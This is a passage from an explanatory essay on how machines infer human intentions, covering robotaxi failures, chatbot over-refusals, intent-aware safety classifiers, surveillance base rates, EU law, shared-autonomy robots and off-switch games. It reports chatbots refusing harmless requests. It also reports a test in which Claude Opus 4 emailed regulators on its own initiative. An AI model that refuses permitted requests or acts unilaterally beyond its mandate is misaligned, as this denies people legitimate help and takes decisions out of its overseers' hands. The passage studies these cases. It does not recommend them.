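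The state's main complaint had even less to do with intention. In Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, a Department of Motor Vehicles spokesman attributes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard" to cars repeatedly entering construction zones. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports 11 cases from Waymo's recall filing in which cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In eight of them, the software did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Cones mean the same thing whoever places them, so these were failures of perception or rules.

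An earlier crash, which led to a separate recall, comes closer to a misread intention. In May, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic signalled by hand for it to stop. Passing vehicles then hid him from view, and once the junction looked clear, the car drove off and hit another vehicle. The software had read the signal correctly but stopped applying it while the officer was out of sight. People tend to stick to their intentions, as Bratman pointed out, so a driver who thinks of the officer as having a plan will expect him to still want the car to wait. Remembering the last signal would also have worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

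In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, blames a more general weakness, saying that an automated car can identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context". His explanation fits the patrol cars and the hidden officer better than it fits the cones.

Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent construction-zone incidents and that its cars hit nothing, but the incidents put road workers, police officers and passengers at risk. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a couple whose taxi drove through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar incidents, but the problem came back. California's freeway ban will stay until the company shows that its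 cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo also says that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. That is a strong record, but it is little evidence of how well the cars understand police officers, because most of those miles won't have included an officer directing traffic.

### Refusals that misread the user

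When a chatbot refuses a request, it has often guessed at the user's purpose. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied how such refusals feel to people who use chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One man had remarked that a single drink now tired him out, unlike when he was young. The chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. A woman thinking about ritual uses of a prayer got the reply "I can't break curses for you", though she hadn't asked it to.

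These errors left users embarrassed, angry and feeling watched by the system. One professional contrasted the refusals with her own practice. If a client asked where to find methamphetamine, she would ask why the client wanted it, because the reason might be a landlord who accepts the drug instead of rent. Users wanted the system to ask a similar question before refusing.

The interviews show how a misreading can hurt people, but not how common misreadings are. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the scenarios in the survey came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post bad experiences. Some refusals were also right. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later thought it had been correct.

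One possible fix is to train the software that screens requests to work out the user's intention explicitly. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to read 1,275 difficult requests, write a sentence on what each user was trying to achieve, and label the request safe or harmful. They then trained a small model to write down the intention before giving its verdict. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. The model averaged 0.818 across five tests when training rewarded only correct verdicts, and 0.836 when training also rewarded intentions that matched the human descriptions. GPT-5.4, without special training, scored 0.815.

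The gain is small and uneven, with better scores on three tests and worse ones on two. It was largest on a test of real conversations and on one made up partly of harmless requests that sound dangerous, as in the case of the man with the drink. A simpler version of the classifier sometimes missed harmful requests that had a cover story, such as being presented as fiction. In a few other cases it described a harmless intention correctly but still classified the request as harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. A machine can therefore identify a person's intention correctly and still not use it in its judgement, as happened with some of the agents in the simulated houses.

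The annotators inferred what people meant from the text of their requests alone, without asking them, and agreed only moderately on which requests were harmful. The classifier learned to interpret people as the annotators did, which is useful, but it could repeat their misunderstandings. For example, it might interpret a request from someone with an unusual religious practice no more accurately than the annotators would.

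A company can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by rewriting the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models to see whether such instructions help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or only make them refuse more. They used two standard measures:

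d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it refuses both kinds more readily.

With vague instructions, such as to prioritise safety, the averages were 2.36 for d′ and 0.51 for c. With detailed instructions that included what to do when in doubt, they were 2.41 and 0.36. The change in c was clear, but the change in d′ could have been chance. A model with the first pair of values would refuse 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones. With the second pair, it would refuse 80% and 5.8%, which means refusing about 12 more of every thousand harmless requests.

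If a manufacturer responds to a theft by telling its care robots to be more careful, the robots will probably likewise refuse more thieves and more honest nephews, without getting better at telling them apart. Instructions did help with unclear requests. Telling models to ask about them raised the share of replies that did so from 32% to 47%, and the users in Tang and colleagues' interviews wanted to be asked.

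The evidence is thinner for the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests. A small older model sorted the replies into categories such as refusals and questions, and a person who checked 105 of the strong models' replies agreed with it on 69%. Still, all 13 models refused more readily when their instructions stressed refusing rather than answering.

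### When the machine or its maker tells the police

A machine that misjudges intent may wrongly refuse a request, which affects the person who asked, or wrongly report somebody, which can lead to a visit from the police. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes tests in which the model came across apparent fraud while working as an assistant. In one, it found signs that a drug company had falsified trial data, and it emailed regulators. The testers had given it access to email and told it to act boldly, so this was not its ordinary behaviour. Anthropic warned that such reports could be mistaken if the model had incomplete or misleading information. A clumsy correction can look like falsified data in a spreadsheet, and an employee might be held responsible for either.

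The opposite error is to stay silent. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had in June 2025 banned an account belonging to the suspect, when its monitoring flagged the account for misuse connected with violence. Staff had considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, which the company required before making a report. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting and later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would report the same account if it found it today.

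The machine flagged the account, and people then judged whether a disturbing conversation expressed an intention. In Bratman's terms, they were looking for a plan and judged that the conversation fell short of one. Many people write about violence without planning any, and the messages of those who do plan it may look no different at that stage, so the intention was harder to judge then than it seems now. The victims and their families suffered the consequences of the decision not to report the account. A lower standard for reporting would catch more dangerous users, but it would also send the police to more people who are not dangerous. How many more depends mainly on how rare dangerous users are.

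### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

Some companies sell camera software that is supposed to spot shoplifters from how they behave. Suppose 100,000 people visit a shop, 100 of them steal, and the software flags 90% of the thieves and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other shoppers | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

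Of the 5,085 people flagged, 90 are thieves. The software is useful, since a flag raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to 1.8%, but a guard who stopped everyone it flagged would stop 4,995 innocent people. For even half of those flagged to be thieves, the software could flag only about 0.09% of honest shoppers.

A second check helps if it measures something different. If another test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would leave 81 thieves and about 250 others, so roughly one in four would be a thief. Running similar software on the same footage wouldn't achieve this. Both programs would probably flag a shopper who keeps patting his pockets because he has lost his keys.

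Sellers publish impressive figures, but real error rates are hard to find because few independent tests have checked whether cameras can recognise an intention to steal. Most public trials have tested something easier. At the 2024 Paris Olympics and other events, France tested camera software that looked for predefined situations, such as a person in a closed area or an abandoned bag. An evaluation committee judged that the software performed fairly well on closed areas and poorly on abandoned objects.

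Transport for London tried to detect crime and fare evasion at Willesden Green station in 2022 and 2023. Internal documents obtained by the magazine *Wired* show that the team had too little footage to train software to recognise aggression, so it looked for raised arms instead. The software also flagged children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers. It detected the movement correctly but did not recognise that the children were allowed through. A camera sold to shops will have the same problem whenever a shopper puts something in his own bag before paying.

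### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some systems of this kind. Two of its bans concern what machines infer about people, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One rule bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The other bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

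Neither is a ban on inferring intentions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a face or a way of walking, but the ban for workplaces and schools mentions only emotions. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a supermarket may use cameras to detect customers who seem about to commit a robbery without breaching that ban, provided that it doesn't track its staff and has enough safeguards. The shop in the example could therefore comply with the ban while suspecting 4,995 innocent people, though data protection law might still stop it.

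The bans would apply oddly in the resident's kitchen. Her home is also her hired carer's workplace, so a robot that inferred the carer's anger from her face could fall under the emotion ban, while one that did the same to a visiting nephew probably wouldn't. The ban on crime prediction targets something closer to prejudice, such as using a visitor's age, debts and personality to predict that he will steal. A system that saw him hide the pill box in his sleeve would instead be relying on a fact about what he did.

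### Do people want a machine to watch for rule-breaking?

People seem to dislike the idea of AI making moral decisions, but they are more open to AI that checks whether others follow rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on this. In one, 259 people read about a shoe company that wanted to manufacture ethically, then rated how likely they were to buy its shoes on a seven-point scale. Those who read that an AI system checked the factories averaged 4.88, and those who read that an executive did averaged 4.53. In a version about a bank, the gap was one point. People there also thought the AI less likely than the human to have ulterior motives, rating it 3.02 on average against 4.36.

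That trust had limits, since people's willingness to buy fell from 4.85 to 3.49 when they read that the AI had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines. It fell about as far when the story was about an executive who had done the same.

In the last experiment, 302 Americans directly rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale where 100 meant a full preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. Both averages are below the midpoint, so people leaned towards the human in both cases, though only slightly for applying rules. The earlier results may partly reflect the alternative people were offered, an executive in a company that tied its executives' pay to profit.

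A care robot would share the AI's advantage of having no ulterior motives, since it doesn't stand to inherit from the resident as her nephew might. But that wouldn't help it tell a thief from a man on his way to the garden. The people in these experiments were also customers judging a system that checked a company's labour practices, and none of them had to imagine being a visitor whom the machine suspects.

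## What should a robot do when it is unsure what someone intends?

A robot can choose how to respond to a visitor without first settling whether he is a thief. The best choice depends on how much harm each action would lead to if he is innocent and if he isn't. Suppose he is heading for the front door with the pill box. The robot can do nothing, ask him what he is doing, or alert the woman's carer. In the table, 0 means no harm, and 100 is the harm done if he steals the pills and nobody notices.

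| | He is innocent | He is taking the pills for himself |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Ask him | 2 | 30 |
| Alert the carer | 20 | 5 |

These losses are invented. The 2 stands for a moment of awkwardness, and the 30 would fit if the question made seven thieves in ten put the box back. If p is the probability of theft, the expected losses are:

do nothing: 100p

ask: 2(1 − p) + 30p

alert: 20(1 − p) + 5p

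Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 3% and 42%. The robot should leave him alone below that range and alert the carer above it.

The corridor robot that included a trip to the garden in its list of possible goals put the probability of theft at 25%. Its expected losses are 25 for doing nothing, 9 for asking and about 16 for alerting, so it should ask. The robot that left the garden off its list put the probability at 96%, so it should alert the carer. A robot with a bad list of goals can therefore report an innocent man even if it weighs the losses carefully.

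Being able to ask a question that does little harm protects the man somewhat. A robot that could only do nothing or raise the alarm would raise it whenever it put the chance of theft above 17%, so it would report a man who was probably innocent. But the same arithmetic can make a robot tiresome. If its starting estimate is 5%, it should question everyone who picks up the box. If only one visitor in a thousand steals, it should question nobody without further evidence.

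Somebody has to choose the losses, and the choice matters as much as the inference. A manufacturer may prefer numbers that protect it from lawsuits. The resident has a better claim to choose, since the pills and guests are hers, but a false alarm harms the visitor rather than her. If she disliked her son-in-law and cut the loss for a false alarm from 20 to 1, the robot would report him whenever the probability of theft passed about 1%, and would never ask first. If the loss were 50, it would ask at probabilities up to about 66%. It seems reasonable to let the resident set most of the losses, but to have a regulator or care service set a minimum loss for false alarms to protect visitors.

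### Helping without being sure

When a robot is helping someone move, it can act on a guess without committing to it fully. Suppose the resident has weak hands and uses a joystick to steer a robot arm. In *shared autonomy*, the arm combines her command with the robot's own:

movement = α × r + (1 − α) × h

Here h is the movement she commands, r is the movement the robot would make towards the goal it has inferred, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Designers usually let α rise with the robot's confidence. If she steers left towards a glass at 10 centimetres a second and the robot wrongly infers that she wants the pill box on the right, an α of 0.1 only slows the arm to 8. With an α of 0.6, the arm moves right at 2 centimetres a second.

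Many such systems choose from goals that a designer listed in advance. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to generate the list and keep revising it. Their system uses a *particle filter*, a standard technique that keeps a set of weighted guesses and replaces them as evidence comes in. The language model repeatedly generates possible goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene. The system drops goals that come up only once and gives the rest starting weights according to how often they came up. As the person moves the joystick, goals that call for a similar movement gain weight.

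The system uses these guesses cautiously. It keeps α at 0 until one goal passes 80%, and then raises it only to 0.1. No goal can exceed 95%. If the person's movements go against every goal on the list, the robot hands back full control and the language model suggests new goals. This handles unlisted goals well, because the robot does less when every listed goal fits poorly.

Twelve people tried the method on tabletop tasks, along with direct control and two other systems. When the robot already had suitable skills for a task, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with the new method than with the other two systems. On unfamiliar tasks, they had to do all the steering the first time. The robot learned from this, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded within the 90-second limit, compared with about 67% for one of the other systems. Success rates and total times were similar to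 those for direct control, so the method reduced steering but didn't save time. Eleven of the twelve people preferred the new method.

Users complained about both rival systems. One took over the whole task once it had settled on a goal, and users said it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." The other often resisted users' inputs even though they had told it their goal aloud, and eight of the twelve users ranked it last. A robot can evidently know what someone wants without knowing how forcefully to assist them.

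People also find it hard to correct a guess they can't see. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, make the arm's resistance depend on direction. The arm feels sluggish if the person moves away from the inferred goal when the robot's confidence is low, and it pulls towards the goal when confidence is high. In user studies with grasping tasks, this improved performance and agreement between person and robot compared with both direct control and ordinary shared autonomy. The resident would feel that the arm was heading for the wrong box before it got there.

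### When a question is worth the interruption

Blending works because the person can correct the robot continuously. In other tasks the robot has to decide on a separate action, and a question may save it from a wrong one. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied this in cooking, with a method called BALI that they prepared for the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference. A person says something vague, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts to cook. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the words and the actions so far, and gives each a probability. The robot asks a question when

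H > C × log n

H is the *entropy* of the probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the robot is certain and highest when all n dishes are equally likely. C is the penalty for interrupting. It jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't question the cook too often. Multiplying C by log n, the maximum of H, means the robot compares the penalty with its uncertainty as a share of that maximum.

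The robot then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. If it can't tell whether someone wants oatmeal or a parfait, it might ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

The researchers ran 967 simulated trials in which the robot did not know the list of 30 recipes. Recipes averaged about 23 steps. The table shows how often the robot's first choice of dish was right, averaged over the steps, and how many unnecessary steps it took.

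| Version of BALI | First choice right | Mistakes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model, no questions | 57.5% | 4.90 |
| Smaller language model, with questions | 75.2% | 4.10 |
| Larger language model, with questions | 78.9% | 3.12 |

Asking an average of 1.94 questions per task raised the smaller model's accuracy by almost 18 percentage points. Mistakes fell less, perhaps because many steps, such as fetching a bowl, suit several dishes. Combining words with actions mattered even more. An earlier method that used only dialogue made 13.44 mistakes per task, and one that used only actions made 11.75.

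The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and they had no reason to mislead the robot. Only three trials used a real robot, all with members of the research group, who described their actions aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise them on camera. Computing each step took 12 to 14 seconds, which is tolerable while a pot boils but too slow for the visitor, who would already have left.

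Another drawback of entropy for judging people is that it is the same whether the robot is 96% sure the visitor is a thief or 96% sure he is innocent. Under the loss table, the robot should send an alert in the first case and ask a question in the second. Entropy can also be high when the answer wouldn't matter. If the robot can't tell whether he is bringing the woman her pills in the bedroom or the garden, it is very uncertain about his goal, but she will get her dose either way.

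In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of asking merely to reduce uncertainty. Their system, REVOIR, asks only if the expected improvement in its next action outweighs the downside of asking. It uses a language model to generate several things the user might want and the answer the user would give in each case. It then estimates how good its next action would be after each answer and compares the average with acting straight away.

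In a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences. A system specially trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than a version that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when set to reason harder, so more computation doesn't by itself make a model better at recognising when it should ask.

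REVOIR also accounts for corrections made after the system acts. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often calculated that asking a question would gain nothing. Similarly, a robot needn't ask which cup the resident wants, because it can go back for another if it brings the wrong one. But it can't count on correcting a mistake once a thief has left with her pills.

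REVOIR lets users set the penalty for asking questions, which makes sense when the person who wants help also has to answer. In the pill-box case, the robot works for the woman but questions her visitor. The robot should also consider his discomfort and word its questions to reduce it. Asking "Would you like a glass of water to take with those?" would reveal nearly as much as "Where are you going with those pills?", and an innocent man wouldn't mind it.

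### Making the next move more revealing

A robot can sometimes learn what someone intends without asking. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for *critical decision points*, moments when people with different goals would act differently next. Suppose a cook has gathered vegetables that could go into a salad or a stew. If the robot puts the kale in the pan, it may spoil a salad. If it instead fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, the cook has to take the next step that differs between them. Putting the kale in a bowl would show that the cook is making a salad.

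To find such moments, the robot imagines sequences of moves up to four steps ahead. For every pair of goals, it estimates how differently people with those goals would act next. It then tries to balance choosing steps that are useful for many goals with reaching a point where the person's choice will be informative. Versions with only one of these aims did worse.

In simulations with 30 recipes of about 19 steps each, the full method caused an average of 0.70 unnecessary steps. A method that chose the actions expected to be most informative caused 7.02, because it tended to commit to specific ingredients too early. A third method, which passively updated its estimate of the cook's goal and acted on the most likely one, caused 11.0. However, the full method needs a fixed list of goals and assumes that the person sticks to one. The cooking tests with a real robot were two case studies in which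 one of the researchers was the cook.

This is a fairer way to test a visitor than rearranging the doors, because the robot does something he might want anyway. It could fill the glass of water and hold it out. A man on his way to the woman would probably take it, while a thief would have no use for it. A man taking expired pills to a pharmacy wouldn't want it either, so a refusal would be a reason to question him rather than accuse him.

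The researchers also tried the method in hide-and-seek, where the person has reason to keep their plan secret. The robot steered the hider towards places where different escape strategies would diverge, and caught the hider sooner than it did by exploring at random or giving chase. But a hider who runs left has revealed their route, whereas a thief could conceal their intent by accepting the glass as an honest person would and then carrying it out of the house.

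People often point as they speak to show what they want. In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) built a system that uses both speech and pointing to find an object. A POMDP, or *partially observable Markov decision process*, is a way to plan when some facts are hidden. Here the hidden facts are which object the person means and where it is. The robot gives each possibility a probability and can look around before it commits itself.

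The system treats a pointing arm as a cone of likely directions instead of an exact line. La República's *¿Cómo los perros están ayudando a los robots a entender los gestos* reports that studies of how dogs read human signals inspired this approach. The cone's centre is the average of the lines from the eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist. On recorded examples of people pointing, this average was off by 14.4 degrees on average, compared with 17.0 for the best single line. For each object, the robot multiplies scores for how well the object fits the words, the gesture and what the camera shows.

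| What the simulated robot received | Found the right object |
|---|---|
| Speech and pointing | 89% |
| Speech only | 71% |
| Pointing only | 62% |
| Neither | 48% |
| Wrong pointing | 17% |
| Wrong speech | 9% |
| Conflicting speech and pointing | 2% |

Two good cues help a lot, which would matter to a resident who asks for "the white box" when there are three. The bottom rows are more worrying because a robot that relied on a bad cue did far worse than one that received no instructions. If the resident's words don't match where she is pointing, the robot should ask which box she means before it starts looking.

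The multiplication also assumes that each cue is separate evidence, though He and colleagues acknowledge that speech and gesture are often related. This could favour a liar. If a visitor falsely says "she's in the garden" and points outside, the robot may count one lie as two pieces of evidence. The system has also run on a real four-legged robot, though only in limited tests.

### Leaving the decision to a person

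If the robot remains unsure, it can let someone who knows more decide. The usual mathematical model is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out this game for one person and one robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both receive the reward it gives. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it.

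This changes what her actions mean. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot might conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumed she was doing what was best for herself at each step would misread her choice.

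According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), previous studies of assistance games used around ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds, while its own setting has about 10⁴⁰⁰. But a longer list of goals doesn't determine whom the robot is assisting. In the kitchen, the robot should serve the woman's interests, which the visitor may not share. He has a reason to teach the robot only if he is honest.

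Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would let a person stop it. In their model, the robot has a possible action and can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide.

Suppose the robot is considering locking the medicine cabinet. It estimates a 60% chance that this would protect the woman, worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that it would keep her from pills she needs, worth −10. Locking it at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If she always makes the right choice, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she will allow the action when it helps and stop it when it doesn't. The robot gains from deferring even though it thinks the lock is probably a good idea.

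That changes if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still better than acting at once. At 40%, waiting and acting are worth the same. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, waiting is better as long as she is wrong less often than the robot would be. If the robot were 95% sure that the lock would help, it would overrule anyone who erred more than 5% of the time.

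Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition, for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve. Deferring pays when

σ² × s > |μ| × q

Here μ is the robot's average estimate and σ² measures how uncertain it is. The term s is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as it gets better for her, and q is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The left side is large when the robot is unsure and her choices follow her interests. The right side is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

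They give a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool as a case where deferring fails. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving. They add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. A care robot would need to make a finer distinction. A resident with dementia may be a poor judge of whether she has had her evening pills but an excellent judge of whether the man in her kitchen is her nephew, so the robot should defer to her about the man but not about the pills.

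Under this condition, whether the robot should defer also depends on who holds the switch. A thief would stop the robot exactly when its action was good for the woman, so s is negative and deferring to him is never the better choice, however unsure the robot is.

A robot's confidence also has to match what it knows. If it is overconfident, it will see little reason to wait for anyone's opinion, but it can't propose anything useful if it has no idea what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people choose imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty isn't always enough. The paper also warns against learning methods that produce a single estimate of what someone wants with no measure of doubt.

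Even a sensible person may decide badly if she lacks information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and her assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. Because neither knows both facts, the best joint strategy can be for the assistant to act without consulting her in some cases. In a home, the simplest remedy is usually for the robot to tell the person what it knows. A woman can decide much better if the robot says "He is leaving with your pills, and the nurse gave you tonight's dose at five" than if it only asks "Shall I lock the cabinet?"

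### Refusing, and knowing whom to believe

When the visitor asks the robot for the cabinet key, he is trying to make the decision himself. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a robot that checks an instruction before it accepts it. It should be able to answer five questions:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it now, given its other goals?
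4. Does its role oblige it to obey this person?
5. Would doing it break any rule or principle?

In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot to walk forward, but its sensors detected no support ahead, so it refused and said why. When the person repeated the command, the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked forward the next time it received the command.

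This is much better than a flat refusal. Because the robot gave its reason, the person could respond to it, and the robot changed its answer. The suspicious design in Briggs's earlier thought experiment couldn't have changed its answer this way, because it stopped listening to anyone who had given a forbidden order. But the robot accepted the person's promise without checking it. Although this person was honest, someone who wanted to break the robot could have made the same promise.

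The question about roles can stop some liars, because the robot needn't guess a stranger's intentions if strangers may never have the key. It wouldn't stop a dishonest carer who is allowed to have it. An article in The Conversation about this line of research gives another hard case, in which a child pretends to play catch and then ducks so that the robot throws the ball through an open window. A rule lets the lab's robot decline an instruction that could cause harm, but almost any throw could. The article says that robots will also have to consider the intentions of the people who instruct them.

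Asking is less useful when people may lie. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 25% chance that the visitor is stealing the pills. It asks where he is going, and he says he is taking them to the woman in the garden. If 90% of innocent visitors and 60% of thieves would say this, the probability of theft falls only to 18%. The loss table is also based on seven thieves in ten putting the box back when questioned. If only one in ten did, the loss from questioning a thief would be 90. Asking would then be the best choice only when the probability of theft was between about 16.7% and 17.5%, and at 25% the robot should alert the carer.

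So the robot needs a question that is harder to answer falsely. It could offer to come along to the garden, or call the woman and tell her that her pills are on the way. If 90% of innocent visitors and only 10% of thieves would accept the offer of company, an acceptance lowers the probability of theft from 25% to about 4%. A refusal raises it to 75%, which is enough for an alert under the original losses. But one in four of the people who refused would be innocent and didn't want a robot following them.
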